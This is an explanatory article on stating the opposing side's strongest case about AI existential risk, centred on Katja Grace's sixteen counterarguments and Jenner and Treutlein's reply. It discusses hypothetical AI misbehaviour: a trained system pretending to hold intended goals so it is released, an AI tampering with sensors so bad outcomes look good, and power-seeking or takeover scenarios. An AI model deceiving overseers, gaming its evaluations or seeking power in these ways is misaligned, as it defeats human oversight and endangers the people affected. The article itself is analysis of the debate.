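# Attempts to State the Other Side's Strongest Case on AI Existential Risk

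## What does it mean to state the other side's strongest case on AI risk?

Researchers, philosophers and forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Their estimates of the chance range from near zero to more than 50%. Most people who write on the subject argue for their own side, but some set out the case of those they disagree with, sometimes to check their own reasoning and sometimes to find the source of the dispute. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts and takes the danger seriously, listed many holes in the argument for it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, had two opposed groups argue for eight weeks and summarize each other's views. Philosophers have reconstructed, premise by premise, the argument that AI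 is dangerous. Some people have read an opponent's improved version of their view and replied that they don't hold it.

### Four terms

A strawman is a version of a position weakened to make it easier to refute. The principle of charity, from philosophy, is the rule of interpreting a speaker's words in the way that makes the most sense of them. A steelman is the strongest version of a position one disagrees with, and it may differ from what the position's supporters say.

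The ideological Turing test assesses whether someone can state an opposing view so well that judges cannot tell them from a person who holds it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in a blog post at Econlib (2011). The name alludes to the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Caplan was answering a remark by another economist, Paul Krugman, that American liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted this, at least for people with doctorates from the top social science programs, and offered to bet money on the outcome of a trial. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with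 libertarian readers voting, and whoever fooled more voters would be the better impersonator.

In Caplan's test, the judges hold the view being impersonated. The *Ideological Turing Tests* page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, instead defines the judges as "outside observers". That test is easier, because outsiders may share the impersonator's misconceptions. One reader who replied to Caplan suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would find it much easier to fool a fellow liberal than to fool a conservative. Caplan's stricter version seems right for AI risk, since the point is to learn whether critics understand the people they criticize.

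Caplan also wanted to compare like with like. He wrote that it would mean little if Krugman could not explain Robert Nozick's political philosophy, because that is not Krugman's field. An engineer who misstates a philosopher's argument about AI deserves the same allowance, as does a philosopher who gets the engineering wrong.

An example shows how the four terms differ. RAI UK, a British research programme on responsible AI, sorted written comments from AI researchers into themes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* One researcher complained that people fail to see that current AI is "not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Suppose someone who fears AI wants to restate this opinion.

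- A strawman would be: "Computers only do sums, so they can never hurt anyone." The researcher wrote nothing of the kind.
- A charitable reading takes the phrase about statistics as shorthand. The researcher probably means that a system which fits patterns in data lacks the understanding that stories about scheming machines take for granted.
- A steelman goes further. Training a system to predict text, it might run, gives the system no single aim that it pursues across many circumstances. Without such an aim it has no reason to gather power or to resist shutdown, so even superhuman skill at many tasks need not produce a rival to humanity.

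The steelman is a much better argument than the original comment because it holds even if statistical methods turn out to be extremely capable. But the researcher may not believe it. The researcher didn't mention aims, and might reject the idea that a statistical method could be superhuman in any sense that matters. To pass the ideological Turing test, the impersonator would have to leave out the argument about aims and write as this researcher would, with some impatience at the word "intelligence" and perhaps more interest in misinformation or lost jobs, which other respondents raised. A panel of like-minded researchers might well recognize that an outsider wrote the steelman.

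### The dispute and the two camps

The argument for worry has many versions, but most of them share a core, the basic case:

> People will probably build AI systems far more capable than humans, and some of those systems will have goals. Those goals will probably be bad for us, because nobody knows how to give such a system exactly the goals we would want, and because systems with very different goals would have reason to seek the same things, such as resources and survival. These systems will be able to take control from people, and humanity will then die out or lose its future for good.

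The idea in the middle sentence, that different goals lead to the same means, is called instrumental convergence. Grace put it more casually in IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). She said that systems with their own goals acquire resources to achieve them, and that in the long term any goals "not prioritizing human welfare" will come into conflict with humans.

A short form of the skeptical reply goes premise by premise:

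> Very capable AI may remain a tool that does the task it is given, without pursuing goals of its own across many circumstances. If systems do have goals, developers will notice and correct the bad ones along the way, as engineers have done with faults in other technologies, and a goal can be slightly wrong without being deadly. Intelligence alone is also not enough to take control of a world in which people, institutions and other AI systems hold most of the resources and can resist.

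A person who accepts only part of this reply may or may not still be worried. The basic case for AI risk needs all of its steps, so a skeptic has to refute only one. But the skeptic has to refute it thoroughly, because a step that is merely doubtful can leave a risk large enough to care about.

The Forecasting Research Institute calls the two camps "skeptics", who put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century very low, and "the concerned", who put it at roughly a tenth or more. Views also vary within each camp. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gathers second-hand estimates of the probability of doom from well-known people. It lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, at above 95%. Of two pioneers of modern machine learning, it lists Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Yann LeCun at below 0.01%. These numbers do not all measure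 the same thing, because "doom" can mean extinction, a wider existential catastrophe, or a permanent loss of human power. Even so, Yampolskiy and Bengio, who both count as concerned, are very unlikely to agree on how strong each step of the basic case is.

In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend), now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Irving's claim is mainly about how likely catastrophe is, and Christiano's is mainly about how soon it could come, so an opponent who answered one would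 still have to answer the other.

Skeptics also differ from one another. Some accept the framing of the basic case but think one of its premises is false, while others object to giving it so much attention. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and violations of privacy. This complaint is about priorities, so someone could make it while thinking the long-run risk is real, and rebutting the three-sentence reply above would not answer it.

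Most AI researchers have written nothing on the question, so surveys are the best guide to what they think. AI Impacts has polled people who publish at top AI venues since 2016. It headlined the results of its 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the words "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, whose estimates varied widely. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates. Results were similar across the four variants of the question asked in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys,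 the median was 5% on three variants and 10% on the other. Depending on the variant, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

A large minority of these researchers, perhaps half, would count as concerned, while the median researcher, at 5%, falls between the two camps. Many of the people best placed to judge are on neither side, which matters when a writer refers to "the other side".

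RAI UK reached a different conclusion from its own survey, that AI researchers are not concerned about an existential threat. The two results may be compatible. Of the comments that RAI UK sorted, 8.8% were about misinformation and 7.1% about the impact on jobs. A researcher who would answer "5%" to a direct question about extinction may never bring the subject up unprompted. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers could hold that view without thinking extinction likely, since a 5% chance would be enough for many people to want a slowdown or a stop.

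### Three tests for a restatement

Three tests apply to any attempt to state the other side's case, and an attempt can do well on one and badly on another.

**Recognition** means that the people who hold a view accept the statement of it as theirs. The ideological Turing test is the formal way to check this, but few writers on AI risk have taken it, so the usual evidence is what the other side wrote in reply. It matters who replied, because views vary within each camp. Yampolskiy might find a summary of the concerned view far too mild even if Bengio would endorse it.

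The **strength** of the stated argument depends on whether its premises are plausible, whether its conclusion follows from them, and whether it survives the replies that opponents actually make. People who hold the view have no special authority on this, because they can be wrong about which of their own arguments is best.

A statement of the other side's case can be judged by its **effect**, meaning whether it changed the view of its author, a neutral reader or an opponent. The cleanest evidence comes from asking people the same question before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did this with the audience at a Harvard event, and its starting figures show one difficulty with the method. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers surveyed in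 2023. The surveys asked slightly different questions, and AI had progressed for more than two years between them, but the paper also cites self-selection, since the audience had chosen to come. What changes the views of such an audience may not change those of skeptics who did not attend.

A steelman can easily be a strong argument that the people who hold the view don't recognize as their own, as in the example of the statistical methods. The reverse happens when people hold a view for poor reasons. An accurate account of their reasoning is then a weak argument, and a critic who gives one will seem to be attacking a strawman to anyone who knows a better version.

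Whether people recognize a restatement as their own view can also depend on things other than its argument. Soon after Caplan's post, a libertarian at a law blog tried to write as a liberal and described the results in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011). More readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He blamed this partly on the readers' wariness, since they already knew he was a libertarian, and partly on his not using much aggressive rhetoric. More of that rhetoric might have won him votes without making the case for liberalism any stronger. Published restatements of views on AI risk are signed, so their readers are forewarned too, and when people who hold a view complain that a summary "doesn't sound like us", they may be objecting to its tone.

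A statement's effect on readers is only loosely tied to its faithfulness and strength. A caricature can persuade readers who have never encountered the real view. Even a faithful and strong statement can change no one's mind, because readers had already weighed the argument or because their disagreement rests on something it does not mention. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exchange, for example, forecasts barely changed.

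Caplan argued that a position is less likely to be correct if someone can explain it correctly and still disagrees with it, and more likely to be correct if learning to explain it leads almost automatically to agreement. He granted that this criterion is imperfect, especially for highly idiosyncratic views. On AI risk, it may count against both sides. A skeptic who can pass for a concerned expert and remains a skeptic is evidence against the basic case, while a concerned expert who can pass for a skeptic and remains concerned is evidence against the reply. If both camps have similar numbers of such people, Caplan's criterion favours neither, and better mutual understanding probably would not end the dispute.

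## What did Katja Grace argue against the case for AI risk?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out her understanding of the argument that AI poses an existential risk, or "x-risk", and then described sixteen gaps in it. She dated the post 31 August 2022, and AI Impacts (2022) published it on its blog that October.

She had been looking for such gaps for some time. AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview, already covered weak points in the arguments for catastrophe. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* (2023), she recalled that more than ten years earlier, when she cared more about development aid and sustainability, she met people who worried about AI. They told her AI was the more important problem, and she felt that nobody had explained clearly enough why. She wrote the post partly to get feedback before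 drafting AI Impacts' reference pages on the arguments.

The post lists arguments that occurred to Grace, without reviewing the literature, and she warns that other writers may have already answered some of them. She uses "gap" to mean a place where she doesn't know what supports the next step. She thinks someone could probably fill some of the gaps, so pointing them out is a weaker criticism than saying the steps are false.

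Grace's post states the other side's case in an unusual way. She based the argument for worrying about AI on many conversations with people who believe it, so they should recognize it. She doesn't attribute the counterarguments to any particular skeptic. She is worried herself and found them by looking for faults in her own side's reasoning, so actual skeptics may have other reasons for their view.

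### The argument she set out to test

Her version of the basic case has three parts, each with its own reasons.

1. **If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.** By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Systems with goals are useful, so people will pay for them. Machine learning, in which developers adjust a system automatically until it performs well, may also produce goals that nobody intended. And "coherence arguments" may imply that a system with some goal-directedness will acquire more, because conflicting preferences get in each other's way.
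2. **Those goals will probably be about as bad, for humans, as an empty universe.** Good goals are hard to find, since most goals give a system reason to control everything and a small error in copying human values may ruin the result. Deadly goals that are useful at first are easy to find: an AI told to maximize company revenue might serve the company well until it was powerful enough to harm society. Even if people knew which goals they wanted, they have no known method for giving them to an AI.
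3. **If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.** The systems could destroy humanity quickly, through extraordinary technology and scheming or through an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself. Or they could gain power and resources little by little, because they are smarter than people.

Two of the sixteen gaps concern the first part, four the second, and nine the third. The last concerns the argument as a whole.

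### Useful goals and dangerous goals

The phrase "goal-directed" may mean different things in parts 1 and 2 of the argument. Customers want systems that get things done, but the claim that almost any goal is deadly relies on something stronger, utility maximization. A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, and a utility maximizer always takes the action that it expects to score highest. Such a system has reason to control anything that affects the score, which could be every resource in the universe. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Their goals seem compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people become rivals for it.

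Grace argues that no physical system can be a perfect utility maximizer, because the calculations are too large. She calls real systems, including people, pseudo-agents because they push toward an outcome in many circumstances without taking every chance to bring it about. She describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat that also controls the windows. Far along the spectrum is a system that upgrades the house, buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. She thinks humans may not be very far along, but she already finds them alarming enough.

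Her argument depends on weak pseudo-agents, which make an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to achieve it or changing themselves to pursue it more consistently. For example, a robot might run on a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough good rules, it could reliably tidy a house. It would not discover strange new ways to tidy the house, because it doesn't search for them. It would also have no tendency to pursue tidiness more consistently over time, unless a rule happened to make it alter its own rules.

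Grace argues that the market may favour weak pseudo-agents over maximizers. A system with goals saves its user the work of deciding how to reach them, and a maximizer would save more. But if maximizers bring disaster whenever their goals are slightly off, they should also cause smaller unwelcome surprises, which owners will want to avoid. Employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. This reasoning works only if the small failures come before the large one. Grace also grants that some of the harm will fall on third parties, so the market will probably settle on more agency than is good for society.

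A host of Hear This Idea contrasted telling an AI to maximize paperclips with telling it to act like a very smart head of a paperclip company. Grace liked the example but objected that executives sometimes think about how to maximize output and how to make their own thinking more goal-directed, so an AI that imitates them could pick up those habits too.

Coherence arguments are harder for her to set aside, because they favour utility maximization specifically. A system with circular preferences could pay for one swap after another and end up with what it had at the start, so it has a reason to straighten its preferences out. Grace accepts that this creates some pressure, but she doubts that the pressure always leads to coherence. Suppose a system ranks four fruits like this:

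> apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

The system notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse. (Oranges beat pears directly, but pears beat apples, and apples beat oranges.) It tries to fix this by lowering oranges to the level of pears:

> apples > bananas > oranges = pears > apples

The system's local repair was reasonable, but the ranking is still circular, so the system is exactly as incoherent as before. Grace suspects such failures are rarer than successful repairs, and she isn't sure the example is a good model of real systems. A worried reader could accept the example and still expect systems to become more coherent on average.

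Grace's other objection to this part of the argument is that it doesn't quantify its claims. Each force that pushes systems toward goals has a finite strength, and disaster requires a certain degree of goal-directedness, more than a rock has and perhaps less than a utility maximizer has. Without measurements of both, the existence of a force doesn't show that it will cause a disaster within any given period.

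### How close is close enough?

Van der Merwe and Stafforini interviewed Grace for their newsletter *Future Matters* around New Year 2023 and asked which weak points mattered most to her assessment. She picked the question of how close an AI would get to human values if its makers tried.

If developers train an AI to have human-like goals, its actual goals will differ from the intended ones by some distance, which Grace calls *d*. The basic case for AI risk holds only if *d* is larger than the largest safe distance, and nobody knows either number.

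Grace first argues that the safe distance between an AI's values and human values is greater than zero. People's values would probably still differ after any amount of reflection, so "human values" are a region rather than a point. Even one person might end up in different parts of the region, depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fall inside it, a future under that AI should be no worse, on average, than a future under some other human. A wider region contains values that incentives can keep in line. For example, particularly evil people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest. This wider region is probably smaller for beings more capable than humans. In a footnote, Grace adds that values can differ in many dimensions, and that the safe distance could be zero in some of them.

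This sets a modest standard. Someone who expected to help shape the future, and who cares much more about their own values than a stranger's, could still lose a great deal to an AI that meets it. Grace concedes this but thinks such a person should worry about more general problems than AI.

Two things increase *d*. A system trained on a finite number of examples will learn an imperfect version of the intended goals. Training might also accidentally create what she calls a monster and researchers call a misaligned mesa-optimizer, a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals so that people will release it. Its actual goals could be almost anything, which would probably make *d* too large. If developers can avoid creating one, she finds it plausible that *d* is very small. Humans seem to learn their values partly from examples, and developers could make an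 AI learn more accurately than humans do, for instance by giving it more data. She also can't think of a slight error that would be catastrophic, and asks whether it would be a disaster if an AI valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy.

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is "fragile", because leaving out one component could ruin everything. A future designed without regard to boredom, for instance, might consist of a single excellent moment repeated endlessly. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong at once, yet AI systems that learn to generate faces from examples almost never leave out the nose. She shows eight generated faces that she did not cherry-pick, though she admits she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a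 face from memory may forget the nose. Systems that learn from many examples make smaller errors, and we can learn little about those from Yudkowsky's thought experiment.

On Hear This Idea, one of the hosts recalled stories in which a genie hears that you want to reach the café as quickly as possible and delivers you there dead. Grace said that current AI is more like a genie that has watched you have many good trips to the café and gives you another like them.

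The face analogy is good evidence that AI can learn something complicated in detail, but weaker evidence about what an AI will pursue, because a system might know exactly what people value and still aim at something else. The hosts of Hear This Idea raised this, and Grace agreed that it was a further problem. But she questioned the usual story about how it arises, in which a system in training behaves well so that its makers will not destroy it. Training alters the system a little after every response, good or bad, so good behavior does not protect it from change. To scheme, the system would have to know which changes it preferred, which might require understanding how its own mind works. She said she did not know enough about the subject to be confident, and acknowledged that good behavior might end training sooner and so leave more of the system intact.

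The remaining gap in this part of the argument applies even if an AI's values are nothing like ours. Taking over the universe makes sense only for someone who cares enough about the distant future. A person whose main goal is to win their current timed chess game should not stop to gather resources for playing better chess. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so they may have little reason to pay for AI that does, although AI could also develop long-term goals without anyone asking for them.

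### Whether intelligence is enough

People introducing AI risk often say that humans triumphed over other animals by being more intelligent, so something more intelligent still would triumph over humans. Grace thinks this mistakes the source of human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace argues that human-level intelligence by itself gets you almost nothing: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Much of Bob's power did come from intelligence, but it was the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between her time and his, who shared and saved up their discoveries. Bob also has banks, instant messaging and other ways to coordinate with strangers.

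Grace argues that an AI twice as smart as any human would have the same technology as everyone else, and perhaps a larger share of it, rather than technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant scientist John von Neumann working on it. In her view, anyone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than a person to make even better weapons has confused a human with a human society, an error of "a factor of about a hundred thousand". She allows for exceptions in fields that depend on a few outstanding people. If no human can solve a certain mathematical problem, then human society can't either, so an AI slightly better than the best human could surpass all of society by solving it.

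What an AI can do also depends on what people let it do. If AI systems have no legal rights and their owners keep the proceeds of their work, they may have trouble building up power of their own. But Grace acknowledges that the argument could also strengthen the case for risk. AI systems are probably better than humans at sharing knowledge and coordinating, so if power comes from these, their position could be even stronger than the usual argument implies. The example of Alice and Bob counts mainly against a rapid takeover by a few somewhat superhuman systems, and much less against a slow takeover by a large population of them.

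Several other gaps also concern how large AI's advantage would be. People will have AI tools of their own. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had image generators. Agents keep some advantages over people with tools, such as the smoothness of using one's own mind, but Grace thinks this matters most for brief, unimportant tasks. Someone quick at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone can get out a calculator for a large financial decision. Employers have reason to avoid an AI whose values they cannot check, even if those values happen to be good. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room overall, so this last gap is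 one of her weaker ones.

She also doubts that greater intelligence will beat advantages such as money, allies and trust. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. She cites chess ratings in reply to the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to show much. About 2,000 points separate the best players from the worst, and by informal estimates somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points separate amateur play from random moves, so the differences among humans are large compared with the gap between random and amateur play. Still, these comparisons are weak evidence about a mind far beyond the human range.

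Grace argues that even an AI system that could take over might have no good reason to. She would like some good romance, and she grants that owning the universe might help, but she doesn't consider it because it is "super duper duper expensive and hard". The same is true of nearly every human goal. A weak form of instrumental convergence still holds, since almost any goal gives some reason to want more resources. But the basic case for AI risk needs the strong form, in which takeover is worth the effort. Takeover is probably easier for an advanced AI than for Grace, but someone still has to show that it is easier by enough to turn a laughable plan into obviously the best one.

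Her last three gaps in this part can be told briefly:

- Whether AI systems can take over depends on how much thinking they do in total. If together they are slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably can't, and if they match a million human civilizations, they probably can. In the interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini she proposed working through fractions: how much of the new "cognitive labor" will pursue goals at all, and how much of that will pursue goals that humans would prefer to avoid.
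- A feedback loop in which AI improves AI may be slow. Technology has long helped to improve technology without exploding.
- Concepts such as "control" and "power" are vague. She guesses that someone could clear this up without harming the argument.

### The same argument about corporations

In the sixteenth gap, Grace tests the whole argument by restating the basic case with corporations in place of AI systems. A corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because that is profitable. Its goals are not human goals, and a corporation that seeks only revenue may become powerful enough to harm society. It can also do many things that no individual can. The same reasoning then implies that corporations should take control of the future from humanity. A few parts of the case, such as the remarks about machine learning, don't apply to corporations, but she considers them inessential. Most people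 think that corporations cause real problems, but few expect them to end the world, so the argument seems to prove too much.

The obvious replies are that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, and that they may not be smart or coherent enough to be deadly. Grace argues that the basic case, as people usually state it, mentions neither point. If such differences are what make AI deadly and corporations tolerable, the argument has to include them and show that AI is on the dangerous side of each. She told van der Merwe and Stafforini that the comparison shows the case to be insufficient but does not show that AI is safe. Humanity already lives among superhuman agents whose goals differ from its own, so what matters is how powerful the new ones will be. On Hear This Idea she mentioned a darker answer, that corporations are destroying humanity, only very slowly, and that AI would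 speed them up.

Many of the other gaps also arise where someone has found a force that pushes toward danger, and Grace wants to know how strong it is. She told van der Merwe and Stafforini that people around her tend to expect a thing to be "either infinitely intense or zero", and so expect any feedback loop to take over the world in seconds.

### Sixteen pictures of the world

After every gap, Grace describes what the world might look like if that gap matters. The table condenses her descriptions.

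| Part | Gap | The world if the gap matters |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | "Goal-directed" has several meanings | AI systems trade stocks, direct traffic and try to make Walmart profitable, and none tries to remake the universe for its task |
| Goals | The push toward goals may be too weak | Most customers want systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn inputs into text or images; training never produces an agent unexpectedly |
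| Bad goals | Small differences in values may be harmless | Someone who hears a system's intentions can't guess whether it is an AI or a human |
| Bad goals | AI values may land close to ours | Systems usually care about what their makers trained them to care about, as far as anyone can tell |
| Bad goals | Value may not be fragile | An AI lands near a person's values and creates a world about as good as that person's best utopia |
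| Bad goals | Goals may be short-term | Clever agents help with near-term matters and have no reason for grand schemes |
| Takeover | Human power comes from shared knowledge | Each AI contributes more than the best human geniuses but less than society, and its owners take the proceeds |
| Takeover | People with tools may keep up | Agents are best at rapid interaction, while tool AI does most advanced science |
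| Takeover | People may not trust AI | Where trust matters, the job often goes to people and simpler systems |
| Takeover | Some tasks have little room for improvement | Better ads meet better resistance, and superb AI prosecutors meet superb AI defenders |
| Takeover | Intelligence may not win | AI systems own nothing and cannot vote, but they keep trying to persuade people to hand them power |
| Takeover | Takeover may not serve most goals | An AI raises Amazon's market share within broad legality, and people buy too much |
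| Takeover | AI may do little of the world's thinking at first | AI takes decades to do most of it, and by then people have long experience with its power grabs |
| Takeover | AI may improve slowly | AI speeds up AI research about as much as other technologies have sped up their own progress |
| Takeover | Key concepts are vague | The worry turns out to be confused, as with the "population bomb" |
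| Whole | The argument also condemns corporations | Powerful organizations with poorly aligned goals cause problems that people can contain |

The pictures make the counterarguments easier to check. "Goal-directedness is a vague concept" is hard to test, but people can observe whether customers buy agents or tools, whether companies can easily build systems without goals, and whether training ever produces an agent unexpectedly. A skeptic who relies on one of these gaps is making a prediction and should become less confident if it turns out to be wrong.

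The check has limits. An AI that only pretended to share its makers' values would, for a while, produce the same picture as one that really shared them, so the words "as far as anyone can tell" matter a great deal. Several pictures are also safe only for a time. In the world where human power comes from shared knowledge, Grace says AI systems might still take power in the long run. In the world where intelligence does not win, people are surrounded by persuasive, power-seeking systems and stay safe mainly because everyone understands what those systems are, so a reader could accept that picture as realistic and come away more worried.

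### What she concluded

Grace ends the post by guessing that enough of the uncertainties could turn out badly to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern". She did not, at that point, "see how one would come to think it was overwhelmingly likely". The sixteen gaps are therefore mostly an objection to the highest estimates of the risk, such as Yampolskiy's. They are a weaker objection to an estimate of 10%, because someone who holds it already thinks the argument probably fails somewhere.

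Grace did not think any of the counterarguments was decisive. She told van der Merwe and Stafforini that her stored answer for the probability of doom was 7%, which she had reached by estimating the parts of the argument and combining them. On Hear This Idea in 2023 she gave 19% and said that she might now go higher, though that might just be "visceral fear". She also thought that she had probably allowed too little for human folly, since before COVID she would never have predicted that so many people would refuse to wear masks. The Forecasting Research Institute's rough threshold for the concerned camp is 10%, so her first number falls just short of it and her second is above it.

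Her doubts did not make her oppose precautions. About two months after the counterarguments appeared, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, urged people who fear a machine that could annihilate humanity to at least consider trying to prevent anyone from building it. By 2026 she was promoting her own argument for AI risk, and recommended a podcast version of it in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (Grace, 2026). In a blog post that April, she explained the danger as a combination of a vast new supply of cognitive labor, which might be very unequally distributed, and new agents whose values don't favor a long and flourishing human future. Each change alone would probably not threaten extinction, she wrote, but together they are likely to give the new agents most of the new labor.

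## How were Grace's counterarguments answered, and how do they look now?

The most detailed reply to Grace is Jenner and Treutlein's *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (October 2022). The two alignment researchers argued that most of the gaps she identified either have answers in earlier writing or disappear under a slightly different version of the argument. They claimed no new ideas and wanted only to collect the existing answers in one place. They defended a limited conclusion: current alignment techniques are probably not good enough, so if AI keeps advancing without big improvements in them, there will probably be an existential catastrophe eventually. They set aside when that would happen and how hard the improvements would be to make.

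### The changed argument

Jenner and Treutlein said that Grace's outline was roughly the case they would make themselves, and then changed two of its terms. In their sense, a system is goal-directed if it fairly reliably makes some objective happen, whether or not it maximizes a utility function. This covers even an AI that only suggests plans, because the AI and the people who carry out its plans together get results. And where Grace wrote of AI "somewhat more capable" than the best human, they wrote of a series of ever more capable systems. Their argument runs roughly like this:

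> People want some things that are very hard to achieve, so they will keep building AI that can achieve harder objectives. A system can achieve a hard enough objective only in ways that nobody has found yet, and most of those ways involve steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Nobody knows how to make a system avoid those steps, because training rewards results that look good to people, whether or not they are good. Eventually the systems will be able to disempower humanity, and trial and error may not have fixed them by then.

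Some objectives, such as preventing all disease, are hard in themselves, and others become hard because of competition. Grace had imagined AI systems that try to win an election for the Democrats. Such a system could perhaps win by placing ads extremely well, without being dangerous. But if the other party has one too, it has to beat an opponent whose ads are also superb, which takes a more capable system.

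People might stop when the systems start to cause trouble. Jenner and Treutlein saw two ways for this to fail. The trouble may be hard to notice, and society may drift into a world with almost nothing of value in it. Or alignment techniques may work up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly. They thought whether trial and error will keep working until AI can take over alignment research could be a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main dispute.

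### Three gaps under the new version

Grace's first objection was that useful AI may consist of weak pseudo-agents, like her robot that tidies a house by following rules. Jenner and Treutlein agree that a system can drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But they argue that if all of humanity currently can't achieve an objective, a system that reliably achieves it must, "almost tautologically", find new ways to do so, and therefore can't be a weak pseudo-agent.

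That seems right, but the next step, that most new routes are dangerous, is not true by definition. A chess program wins games no human could win by finding moves no human would find, yet it acquires nothing outside the game. The claim is more plausible for preventing all disease, which would require laboratories, money and patients. Grace wanted someone to estimate quantities such as how much more plausible it is. The objective that matters most to the two authors is stopping anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and they concede that their view of how dangerous it would be to pursue this rests on "fuzzy intuitions".

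Their reply about small differences in values is stronger. They accept Grace's point for one kind of difference. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s and U′(s) the value the AI gives it, and suppose the two differ by at most ε for every outcome. The AI can overrate its favourite outcome by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε, so its favourite is at most 2ε worse than the best, which is a small loss for people if ε is small.

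The differences that worry them are tiny in most situations and huge in a few. In their main example, an AI tampers with all the sensors so that people think things are fine when they aren't. Suppose an AI scores a thousand possible outcomes from 0 to 10 and gets 999 exactly right, none of them above 9. In the remaining outcome, the AI has tampered with the cameras and everything looks perfect, so it gives a 10 to an outcome worth 0. Its average error is only 0.01, but if it picks the highest-scoring outcome, it picks the tampered one.

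Grace had said she could not describe a slight error that would be catastrophic, and this is a good candidate. It also weakens her suggestion that more data would bring an AI's values closer to ours. If people rate outcomes by what they can see, the AI learns more precisely what looks good from more ratings. A commenter still worried that AI would have too few examples to learn from, and one of the authors replied that they had probably dismissed this problem too quickly.

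Jenner and Treutlein answer the objection about corporations by arguing that AI systems could scale much further. A corporation, they say, has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it consists of a fairly small number of people who only partly share its aims and have trouble coordinating. They add that economic competition might lead to very bad outcomes in the long term, but far more slowly than AI. They answer the objection, but in doing so they concede Grace's point that the argument needs a premise about scale that her outline lacked. Other readers were less willing to treat corporations as safe, since corporations are the ones building advanced AI.

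The new version most strengthens the third part of the basic case, which is about takeover. Grace doubted that a few somewhat superhuman systems could overpower a whole society, but the new version doesn't depend on that, because stronger systems will follow. A commenter objected that the threshold for takeover will rise too, because people will get better at controlling AI with experience and can use some AI systems to keep others in check. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire started with 168 soldiers, and a far smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire, yet no single soldier today can take over even a small city.

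One author agreed that the response had not dealt with this well, and raised a slower danger instead, in which people might own the whole economy on paper and still find it harder and harder to get what they want. This was a different catastrophe from the one Grace had questioned. The commenter was not sure it would be worse than the present, since people already live among companies and states that sometimes outwit them, and are much better off than people were in the Stone Age.

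### A reader who looked for a reason to change their mind

Another reader thought all three parts of the basic case were likely, and said that coming to doubt any of them would change their overall view of the risk. They looked through Grace's counterarguments for one that would give them such a doubt. They remained worried, but found that much of their disagreement with her depended on one assumption.

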